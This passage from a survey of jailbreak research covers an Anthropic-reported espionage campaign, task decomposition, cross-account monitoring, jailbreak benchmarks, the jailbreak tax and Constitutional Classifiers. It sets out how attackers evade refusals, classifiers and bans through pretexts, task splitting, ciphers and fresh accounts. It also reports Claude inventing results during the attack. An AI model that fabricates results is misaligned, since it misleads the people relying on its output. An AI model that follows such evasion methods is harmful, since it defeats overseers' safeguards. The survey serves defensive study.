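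The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. This pretext was plausible because real security testers do many of the same things with the same publicly available tools. The operators' software also divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic calls the whole approach jailbreaking in its shorter summary of the case. Strictly, only the pretext was a jailbreak, and only if Claude would have refused the tasks without it.

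Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic eventually detected the operators through their sustained activity, and banned their accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

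Outsiders can't verify much of this. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other investigators could look for. It inferred Claude's share of the work from the pace and volume of requests, and it could see only the attackers' use of Claude. It also first described the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

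Anthropic also did not report how many requests Claude refused. It is therefore unclear how many of the small tasks Claude would have done without the pretext, or whether the pretext would have worked if the operators had asked for a whole attack at once.

### What refused steps cost an attacker

Even a few refused steps can matter a great deal. Suppose a project has six steps and the model refuses two of them. A jailbreak works on 30% of tries, the tries are independent, and the attacker allows five for each refused step. The chance of getting through one of these steps is

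1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

and the chance of getting through both is 0.83², or 69%.

Now suppose that each try first carries a 10% risk of a ban that ends the project. The chance that a try succeeds is then 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. The chance that it fails but leaves the attacker free to try again is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. The chance of getting through one step in five tries becomes

0.27 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + 0.63⁴) = 0.66

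and the chance for both drops to 43%.

The risk of a ban also limits how much an attacker gains by retrying. Without it, an attacker who never gave up would eventually succeed. If each try carries a 10% risk of a ban, unlimited tries raise the chance of success only from 43% to 53%, because the ban often comes first.

The number of refused steps matters just as much. If the model refused five steps instead of two, the chance of finishing would be 40% without bans and 12% with them. If the attacker could disguise one of the two refused steps so the model answered it, the chance with bans would rise from 43% to 66%. Decomposition is therefore useful even to someone who has a jailbreak, because when they can disguise a step, they don't have to make repeated, risky attempts to jailbreak it.

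### Does decomposition make jailbreaks unnecessary?

If splitting works this well, attackers may not need jailbreaks, and training models to resist jailbreaks may guard against the wrong attack. Jones and colleagues used no jailbreak, and in the 2025 tests splitting got more out of GPT-5 than any jailbreak did. Brown and colleagues also cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, after asking ChatGPT questions that looked ordinary on their own, such as whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A search engine could have answered that too, so the case is better evidence that such requests go unnoticed than that the chatbot made a difference.

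The reply is that an attacker can't disguise every step. A threatening letter has to contain a threat, and some technical questions are dangerous however innocently someone words them. Brown and colleagues' own results support this. The small model wrote its sub-questions to look harmless, yet GPT-5 answered only 48% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%.

In a further test, on Llama 3.1 8B and an easier set of questions, the team used GCG to jailbreak the sub-questions that the model still refused. Accuracy rose from 84% to 87%. The gain is small, and the jailbreaks probably make the attack easier to detect, but the test shows that the two methods can work together.

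Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several people whose requests Claude or its safeguards blocked. They responded in different ways:

- An Iranian operator was developing spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less consistent when the work came in fragments over later sessions.
- A group in Yemen developing guided weapons hid what its software was for and split the work between sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all.
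- A platform that served virologists sent the prompts Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model.
- A researcher working on bird flu used only Anthropic's weaker models, because classifiers blocked the work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.
- A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed claims to anonymous sources instead.

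Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common each response is. But the refusals left the bird flu researcher with less capable help and led the propagandist to settle for something less dangerous.

The dispute depends largely on how many harmful projects contain a step that is both openly harmful and hard. The benchmarks don't measure this. DecompBench contains only tasks that its designers expected to split well, and Brown and colleagues discarded every question that a weak model could answer. The answer varies by field. In cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work, companies and researchers still disagree about which requests a model should refuse. The answer also changes over time. As open models improve, they can do more of the steps, so attackers need the guarded models for fewer of them.

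### Monitoring across requests

Account monitoring is meant to catch projects like these. To see how much it adds, Brown and colleagues first tested a filter that reads each prompt separately. They measured how often the filter rated a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the sub-questions from decomposition. Training it on examples of each raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

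Their alternative keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts from all their conversations and has a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score for detecting decomposition rose from 0.71 to 0.86. But attackers who adapt to the monitor can make it much less useful. In tests with such attackers, when the monitor was set to catch 90% of them, more than four in five of the users it flagged were innocent. With that many false alarms, a company couldn't close accounts automatically, but it could use the flags to decide which accounts its staff should review.

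In the six-step example, this kind of monitoring would make the four harmless-looking steps risky too. If each of them also carried a 10% risk of a ban, the attacker's chance of finishing would fall from 43% to 28%.

That assumes a ban ends the project. If the attacker can open a new account, so that a ban wastes only one try, the chance of getting through the two refused steps is 63%, close to the 69% without bans. The people behind the virology platform regained access within days of losing their accounts. Brown and colleagues suggest stricter checks on identity or payment, which would make each new account harder to open.

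Monitors also need to look for the right pattern. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a network they had broken into. The accounts in that smaller group had the highest average risk scores.

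The group behind the espionage campaign used 30 techniques from a standard catalog of hacking methods. The median account used 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated as low-risk used more than 30. The group stood out because it had built software to link the steps together and run them with little human involvement. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect this kind of automation.

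Reviewing a user's whole account can reveal a harmful project even when no single request would. In 2026 Anthropic banned a Russian procurement manager who was using Claude to obtain export-controlled goods through intermediaries. The requests for price quotes and supplier lists looked mundane, but the user had also asked Claude to write briefings for a director that openly described the work as a way around European trade controls.

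This becomes harder when an attacker combines models from several companies, because each company sees only part of the work. Anthropic shares findings from its investigations with other developers and governments, which can help them find the rest of the attacker's work. But they can't find the openly harmful steps if the attacker does those with an open model on a private computer.

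## 2024 to 2026: how much a jailbroken answer is worth

An attack success rate depends on what the judge counts as a success. In 2023 many researchers, including Zou's team in the work on GCG, used a simple program as the judge. It searched each reply for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counted every reply without one as a jailbreak. By that rule, a chatbot is jailbroken if it answers a request for a fake doctor's note with a paragraph about the history of letterheads.

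### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Yong, Menghini and Bach reported in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. Their example was the start of what looked like bomb-making instructions. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues sent GPT-4 the same request and read the full replies. GPT-4 did not refuse, but its instructions were too vague for anyone to build anything. It only told the user to plan the device, collect some materials, put them together and test the result.

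The requests were often poor too. In AdvBench, the collection that Zou's team released with GCG, 24 of the 520 requests are for bomb-making instructions. One question in Shen and colleagues' set is whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms", but it lists no symptoms. Another collection includes a question about marijuana edibles that GPT-4 answers without a jailbreak.

Results from different papers were also hard to compare. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine test setups in earlier work on automated attacks. Changing only the maximum reply length could change a success rate by up to 30% when replies were judged only by whether they contained certain phrases, presumably because a longer reply has more room for a refusal.

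### HarmBench: did the model try?

HarmBench is a common test that standardizes these choices. It has 510 harmful behaviors, a fixed reply length and a judge model, a version of Llama 2 13B trained on GPT-4's verdicts. On replies the team labeled by hand, the judge's verdicts matched those labels 93% of the time, compared with 70% for the phrase search. The team also checked candidate judges on awkward cases, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies, or a harmful answer to a different request.

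HarmBench counts a reply as a successful attack if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked. If someone asks for malware and the model writes a program that doesn't run, the attack still counts. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety from its ability. The rule suits a developer who wants to know whether an attack can get past a model's refusals, but it doesn't show whether the attacker got anything useful.

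The exception is copyright, where the software checks whether the reply contains the protected text. Success rates there were fairly low but rose in the largest models. The team suspects that smaller models failed because they couldn't reproduce the text, not because they refused.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked well on all the models. Within a family of models, size made no difference to vulnerability except on copyright, whereas it did make a difference in Ganguli and colleagues' study of RLHF models.

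The team also showed that adversarial training against GCG was practical. They kept a pool of suffixes and updated a few at a time during training, rather than computing each one from scratch, which Jain and colleagues had found too slow. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time against the trained model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, though the training helped less against PAIR and TAP.

### StrongREJECT: did the answer help?

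Souly and colleagues wanted to measure what an attacker gains. Their test, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests that major models refuse and that have checkable answers. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The two ratings run from 1 to 5, and the software rescales them to between 0 and 1. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1) / 2, or 0.875. The paragraph about letterheads scores zero, because a reply with nothing relevant in it counts as a refusal.

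To check the judge, the team paid five people to rate 1,361 replies on the same scale. The phrase search overestimated the human scores by an average of 0.48, nearly half the scale, and the judge from the PAIR paper overestimated them by 0.15. StrongREJECT and HarmBench's judge were both within about 0.01. The phrase search also tended to reverse the human ranking of jailbreaks, with a correlation of −0.39.

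Most known attacks looked much weaker under the new score. Of the 37 that the team tried on GPT-4o, only six averaged above 0.3, and the best averaged 0.74. In the strongest attacks, a language model writes the prompt, as in PAIR. But GPT-4o was still vulnerable, since an attacker who tried every method on each request and kept the best answer would have averaged 0.95.

### How much the judge still matters

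Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the results in three ways: with the phrase search, with a classifier trained on human preferences between replies, and with a Qwen3 model following StrongREJECT's instructions. The table shows average success rates for five of the attacks and for all eight.

| Attack | Phrase search | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
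|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation was the best attack according to two of the judges and the worst according to the third. The third is probably right, because when the team read 50 of Vicuna's replies to translated requests, 31 just translated the request back into English.

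The trained classifier scored translation far higher than the StrongREJECT-style judge did and persuasion far lower, so it isn't simply stricter or more lenient. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for individual replies, so they couldn't say how often each judge was wrong.

Repeated attempts make a judge's mistakes matter more, because each useless reply is another chance to count a success wrongly. The team asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful questions 100 times with no jailbreak. The phrase search counted at least one success for every question. The figure was 50% with the StrongREJECT-style judge and about 42% in an informal reading by one of the researchers. Llama 2 did answer many of the questions, but the phrase search made the problem look more than twice as large as it was.

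A judge can also miss successful jailbreaks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, collected 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak prompts, left out any with a refusal phrase, and labeled by hand whether each gave a complete answer to the original request. About 22% did. StrongREJECT's method, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, found only about a quarter of those. It classified about 81% of the replies correctly overall, but rejecting every reply would have been correct about 78% of the time.

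Huang and colleagues blame the extra text that jailbreaks add, such as a persona's chatter or a story around the answer. Their system, JailMeter, splits a reply into pieces and keeps those that bear on the original request. It checks whether the selection is relevant and concise, revises it if needed, and judges only what is left. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 88% when its final judge was given the whole reply. The comparison with StrongREJECT is less fair, because Huang's team wrote the labeling rule and built a judge to apply it, while StrongREJECT also gives credit for partial answers.

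JailMeter's judge gave some attacks scores far lower than originally reported. These attacks restate the request or revise it repeatedly, and the request can drift from what the attacker wanted. For example, an attacker model might turn a request for a fake doctor's note into a request for a scene in which a patient asks for one. When the chatbot writes the scene, the attack looks successful even though the chatbot hasn't written the note.

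### The jailbreak tax

An answer can be specific, convincing and complete, and still be wrong. Souly and colleagues found signs that jailbreaks themselves cause errors. They applied their jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open model whose makers had removed its safety training, so there were no refusals to overcome. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. These jailbreaks also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions.

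Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a definition:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

The baseline is the accuracy of the same model when it has no reason to refuse. Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answers under the jailbreak. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right at baseline. It is then made to refuse them, but a jailbreak gets it to answer 50, and 30 of those answers are right. Its jailbroken accuracy is 60%, so the jailbreak tax is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 25%. The attacker gets 30 correct answers instead of 80, partly because of the tax and partly because the model still refused half the questions.

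This is hard to measure with harmful questions. Few people can tell a good bomb design from a bad one, and outsiders can't get a version of a closed model that never refuses. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in one of three ways:

- a system prompt that told the model not to answer questions about biology or mathematics
- fine-tuning on examples of refusals in one of those subjects
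- rewording school mathematics problems so that they were about bombs or drug trafficking, which set off the model's existing safety training

The rewording itself might make the problems harder. To control for this, the team made another version about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

The researchers tested eight ways around the refusals on three sizes of Llama 3.1, and some of them on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The loss of accuracy varied greatly between methods. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, PAIR lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 91%, while many-shot prompts lowered it only a little. Fine-tuning the refusals away, or canceling the system prompt with another instruction, barely lowered it. The model had therefore kept its ability, and particular jailbreaks caused the loss.

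A jailbreak's success rate was largely unrelated to the accuracy of the answers it produced. PAIR and TAP got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku on more than 99% of the reworded problems, but jailbreaks lowered its accuracy by up to 26%. The loss of accuracy was not consistently greater for harder mathematics or smaller models. The largest Llama, with 405 billion weights, lost about as much as the others.

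PAIR's poor result seems to conflict with its high StrongREJECT score. One likely reason is that PAIR rewrites the question. A request for a persuasive scam email can be reworded somewhat and still ask for the same thing, but changing one number in a mathematics problem changes the answer. The team was concerned about this, so it also tried a version of PAIR that told the attacker to change only the text around the question. StrongREJECT's judge also rates how convincing an answer sounds, and a convincing answer can be wrong.

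### Newer models lose less

A large jailbreak tax would help defenders, since even a successful attacker would get a worse model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether defenders can rely on this. The Anthropic team applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured the models' accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked Anthropic's safeguards, and 19 of the 28 used ciphers.

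The table shows the percentage of questions the weakest and strongest models answered correctly. The jailbroken figures are averages over all the jailbreaks. Opus 4.6 ran at its maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| WMDP (hazardous biology) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
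| VCT (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Haiku lost an average of 33.1% of its plain accuracy, and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. Most of the Opus loss comes from CloningScenarios, where the model lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Its average loss on the other four tests was 3.5%. The cloning questions are already long, and many of the ciphers make them many times longer.

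A jailbroken Opus 4.6 also scored higher on every test than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, did without a jailbreak. An attacker can therefore get better answers by jailbreaking the stronger model, even if the jailbreak makes it somewhat less accurate.

Much of the improvement came from models getting better at reading ciphers. When Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models, accuracy closely tracked whether the model had decoded the question, and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku could not. Jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy only slightly on any model more capable than Haiku. The team also found that an attack can get past Anthropic's deployed classifiers with almost no loss of accuracy.

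Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that needed reasoning than on those that needed recall. The team measured the need for reasoning by how much a model's score rose when it could work through a question first. The gain was 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 1 point on WMDP. Across all the models, jailbreaks removed 21.8% of the accuracy on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. Following a complicated jailbreak may use some of the capacity that the model needs for the problem, but the team did not test this explanation, and five benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern.

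Jailbreaks also lowered performance in a preliminary test with agents. A version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training carried out open-ended biology research tasks, using tools and delegating work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40% (range 1.7% to 75.6%), compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the question-answering tests. Andriushchenko and colleagues had found almost no loss in jailbroken agents, but they tested only one jailbreak, on much easier tasks. The 40% may overstate the loss a skilled attacker would face, because Zhu and colleagues had only roughly adapted the jailbreaks to agents, and the agents only partly followed the jailbreaks' instructions.

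### Why the two studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaking reduced the performance of more capable models just as much as that of less capable ones, while Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lost less. The results differ partly because the studies tested different models. The earlier study, by Nikolić and colleagues, compared sizes of Llama 3.1, and even the largest was much less capable than the Claude models of 2026.

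Whether the attack preserves the question probably matters more. If PAIR or TAP garbles the question, a better target model can't recover what is missing. The jailbreaks in the Anthropic study are fixed texts and ciphers that preserve the question, so a better model can decode it and answer. This would explain why ability helped in one study and not in the other, although nobody has run both sets of attacks on the same models.

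Zhu and colleagues also combined every jailbreak with ten ways of asking, such as telling the model to decode the text before answering, and reported whichever worked best. No single way was best more than about a fifth of the time, so a study that used only one would have underestimated what a patient attacker could get. They did the same for the plain questions, which keeps the comparison fair.

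The study also used harmless questions, which the models had no need to refuse, so it measured only how much the jailbreaks themselves degraded the answers. The team assumes that the losses would be similar on harmful requests. Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers.

The disagreement matters less to an attacker. The 91% is the worst result in one study and the 7.7% is an average in the other, but an attacker would choose a jailbreak that works and keeps the model accurate, and both studies found jailbreaks with almost no loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on lost accuracy when arguing that a model is safe to release, unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. That advice seems right, even though the evidence for the trend comes from one company's models.

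### From test scores to real harm

Multiple-choice scores can understate how much a jailbreak degrades a model. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing would still get about 25% right. If Haiku guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, its score of 82.2% without a jailbreak means it knows about 76% of the answers, and its jailbroken score of 55.1% means it knows about 40%. The loss is then 47%, compared with 33% when calculated from the raw scores. For Opus 4.6 on the same test, the correction only raises the loss from about 2% to 3%.

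A real attacker also has no list of options to choose from, and has to notice if an answer is wrong.

Small losses in accuracy can add up over a long project. Suppose a project has ten steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a jailbreak lowers the model's accuracy by 7.7%, to about 88% per step, the chance falls to 27%. A capable attacker would catch some mistakes and lose less, but a novice, who needs the model most, would catch fewer.

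None of these studies followed people who tried to use the answers, and a correct answer may add little to what an attacker could find anyway. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer in under an hour, so that researchers could check the replies and publish them safely. A high score therefore shows that a jailbreak works, but it doesn't show that an attacker needed the jailbreak to get the information.

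HarmBench partly addresses this with requests that come with their own background material, such as details about a particular person to deceive. One of its developers searched Google for answers to 20 of these requests, spending ten minutes on each, and found none, but found answers to half of a sample from AdvBench. A chatbot could therefore save an attacker some work on such requests. But HarmBench's judge counts a clear attempt as a success, so a high score doesn't show that the answers would have worked.

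## From 2025: classifiers around the model

By 2025 developers had good reasons to put a separate check between the chatbot and the user, which could block a harmful answer even after a jailbreak had worked on the model. Every family of attack had got past trained refusals, and training a model against one family did little to stop the next. Models were also becoming more useful to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic may release a model with such abilities only if its safeguards keep the risk acceptable, and that is hard to argue when users keep bypassing the model's refusals.

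*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Anthropic built in response. The researchers focused on universal jailbreaks because a novice who can't check the answers would need detailed, reliable help with nearly every step of a weapons project.

### From written rules to training data

The system adds two safeguard classifiers to Claude, one for prompts and one for replies. Both learn from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what to allow and what to block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted categories matter because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might well block homework questions.

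A version of Claude with no training to refuse writes requests that cover every rule and answers them. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks, including long prompts and multi-turn conversations, much as the attacker did in the 2022 study by Perez and colleagues. Anthropic adds harmless requests from contractors to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the chatbot.

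The classifier for replies has to work while Claude is still writing, because users see the words as they appear. After each token it estimates

p(t) = P(the whole reply will be harmful | the first t tokens)

and the system cuts the reply off once p(t) crosses a threshold. A reply about cleaning products might score 0.05 for three sentences and then jump to 0.9 when it turns to making a toxic gas. The user would see the three sentences and nothing more. Trained refusals mostly take effect in the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues found, whereas this check continues to the end.

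### The prototype and its red-teamers

Anthropic first built a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part over two months. The best estimate is that they spent roughly 4,720 hours in total, though Anthropic usually gives the figure as more than 3,000.

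To score the answers, the team had an unguarded model answer the same questions and turned its replies into checklists. An answer counted if it earned at least half the unguarded model's points. None of the 113 reports that participants submitted succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Only four reports got an answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest.

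Even these partial successes probably overstate what the attackers achieved. Some of the highest-scoring reports contained very long answers that gained points through their length. In others, the attackers had reworded the question so innocently that the answer lost much of its value. One report seemed to show a complete success, until the team found a software error that had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier triggered.

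The team then ran a sample of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system, to see how much each layer contributed.

| System | Prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | about 16% |
| Claude with trained refusals | about 14% |
| Claude with the input classifier added | 2% |
| Claude with both classifiers added | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because participants often changed the meaning of the question. But trained refusals stopped few of the attacks that would have worked on an unprotected model, and the classifiers stopped most of the rest.

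The prototype was also unusable as a product, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on claude.ai.

### A version people could use

For the next version, the team expanded the list of permitted subjects, adjusted the thresholds, narrowed the rules to chemical weapons and built the classifiers from a smaller model. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. They succeeded 86% of the time on Claude without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The team had thrown out prompts that failed even on a model with no safety training, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often jailbreaks work in general.

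Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance. Users with chemistry questions ran into false refusals more often than others did. The system refused more traffic, about 1.74%, when the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of weapons. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

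In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. Four participants got through all eight questions, none of them before the sixth day. Anthropic judged that one had a true universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. It paid the four $55,000 in total.

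Participants found a universal jailbreak in under a week, but the contest made their work easier in two ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real novice could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not act against people who repeatedly triggered them.

### Why a small error rate matters

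An extra refusal rate of 0.38% sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how rare harmful requests are.

Suppose that a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and that one in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. That makes 100 harmful conversations. A classifier that catches 95% of them flags 95. If it also flags 0.38% of the harmless conversations, it flags another 38,000. The chance that a flagged conversation is really harmful is

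95 / (95 + 38,000) = 0.25%

or about one in 400. The classifier is right about the vast majority of conversations and wrong about nearly all the ones it flags.

If the false-positive rate falls to 0.05%, the classifier would flag 5,000 harmless conversations, and about one flag in 54 would be correct. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% instead would add only five correct flags and leave the 38,000 false ones. When harmful requests are this rare, reducing false positives increases the share of correct flags far more than improving detection does.

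A company can tolerate a classifier whose flags are often wrong if the only consequence is a blocked reply, since most of the people affected will rephrase. It can't ban 38,000 customers a day, or have staff read that many conversations closely. The mistakes also affect some users more than others, so a chemistry teacher might see several a week while most users would never see one.

### The 2026 successor

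In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce the costs of the first design and close a gap in it. The older system judged prompts and replies separately, and a reply can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't been given the prompt. The new system uses an "exchange classifier" that judges the two together. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run.

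The team offset the extra computing by screening in two stages. The first stage uses little computing. It checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first stage can flag exchanges readily because a false alarm uses only a little more computing and doesn't itself cause a refusal. In the final system, it passed on about 5.5% of traffic. In the example above, the second stage would check 550,000 conversations a day and block about 5,000.

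The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations that Claude already produces while writing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for an open model with 27 billion weights, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training the probe raised an awkward problem. The labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If training treated every token alike, the probe would learn to be half suspicious of any opening that harmful and harmless exchanges share. The team therefore weighted each token's share of the error by the probe's own score z at that point:

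weight(t) ∝ e^(z(t))

A token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can then rate a harmless opening as harmless without penalty and learns mainly from the passages that look most dangerous. The team also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't set off an alarm.

Averaging the probe's score with the separate classifier's worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, and a second check adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first.

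The table compares four versions. A jailbreak is "serious" if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
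| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the classifiers need less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation, down from 23.7% for the first version.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the drop doesn't come from the new architecture. A developer can also lower any classifier's refusal rate by raising its threshold, but the classifier then misses more attacks, so the refusal rate means little without the robustness figure.

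The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one serious jailbreak, compared with the three to four expected at the older design's rate. A system no better than the old one would do that well by luck about 12% of the time. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, but needed substantial effort and automated tools to do so.

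Attacks that got past the older design often made the model perform worse. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the difference between the two suggested that someone could find an attack that reduced performance less. Zhu and colleagues later reported an attack that barely reduced it.

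### Defenses that only faced old attacks

The 4.4% in Anthropic's automated test came from a fixed set of prompts, some of them designed to evade classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how badly fixed tests can mislead. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They chose and tuned a method for each defense and used a lot of computation.

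Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. Two had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks but let through over 95% in this study, and a third went from 2% to 96%. Circuit breakers, the defense that disrupts harmful internal states, failed every time. The most resistant of the four filters still failed 71% of the time. In a separate competition with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario. The team's automated attack succeeded in 69% of the scenarios where it could be compared with people.

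A fixed test is easy to pass because the designers of a defense know the attacks in advance and often train on them. OpenAI's late-2023 patch against forum prompts had the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should be evaluated by seriously trying to break it, and that even a failed attempt can't prove the defense secure.

The study's results don't transfer directly to Anthropic's classifiers, which were not among the 12 defenses tested. Most of those defenses were meant to stop prompt injection, and at least three of the four filters were far smaller than the language models Anthropic uses. Anthropic had also paid people to attack its system adaptively, as the study recommends. The study does give reason to distrust figures like the 4.4%, and the results from the bounty program and public challenge are better evidence.

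Fixed tests are still an easy way to compare defenses. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested 15 defenses against 19 known attacks and found that no single defense was best in every case. Well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. An attacker who adapted to the combination would presumably succeed more often than the known attacks did, and Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several filters did not stop their attacks.

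*The Attacker Moves Second* deliberately leaves out how much time and computation an attack takes. It tests whether an attacker with ample resources can break a defense, so a defense counts as broken whether it fails in a minute or after a day of heavy computation. The difference may matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to release a model.

### Looking across many requests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests companies' safeguards by attacking them. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that its automated attack had produced universal jailbreaks against two deployed classifier systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

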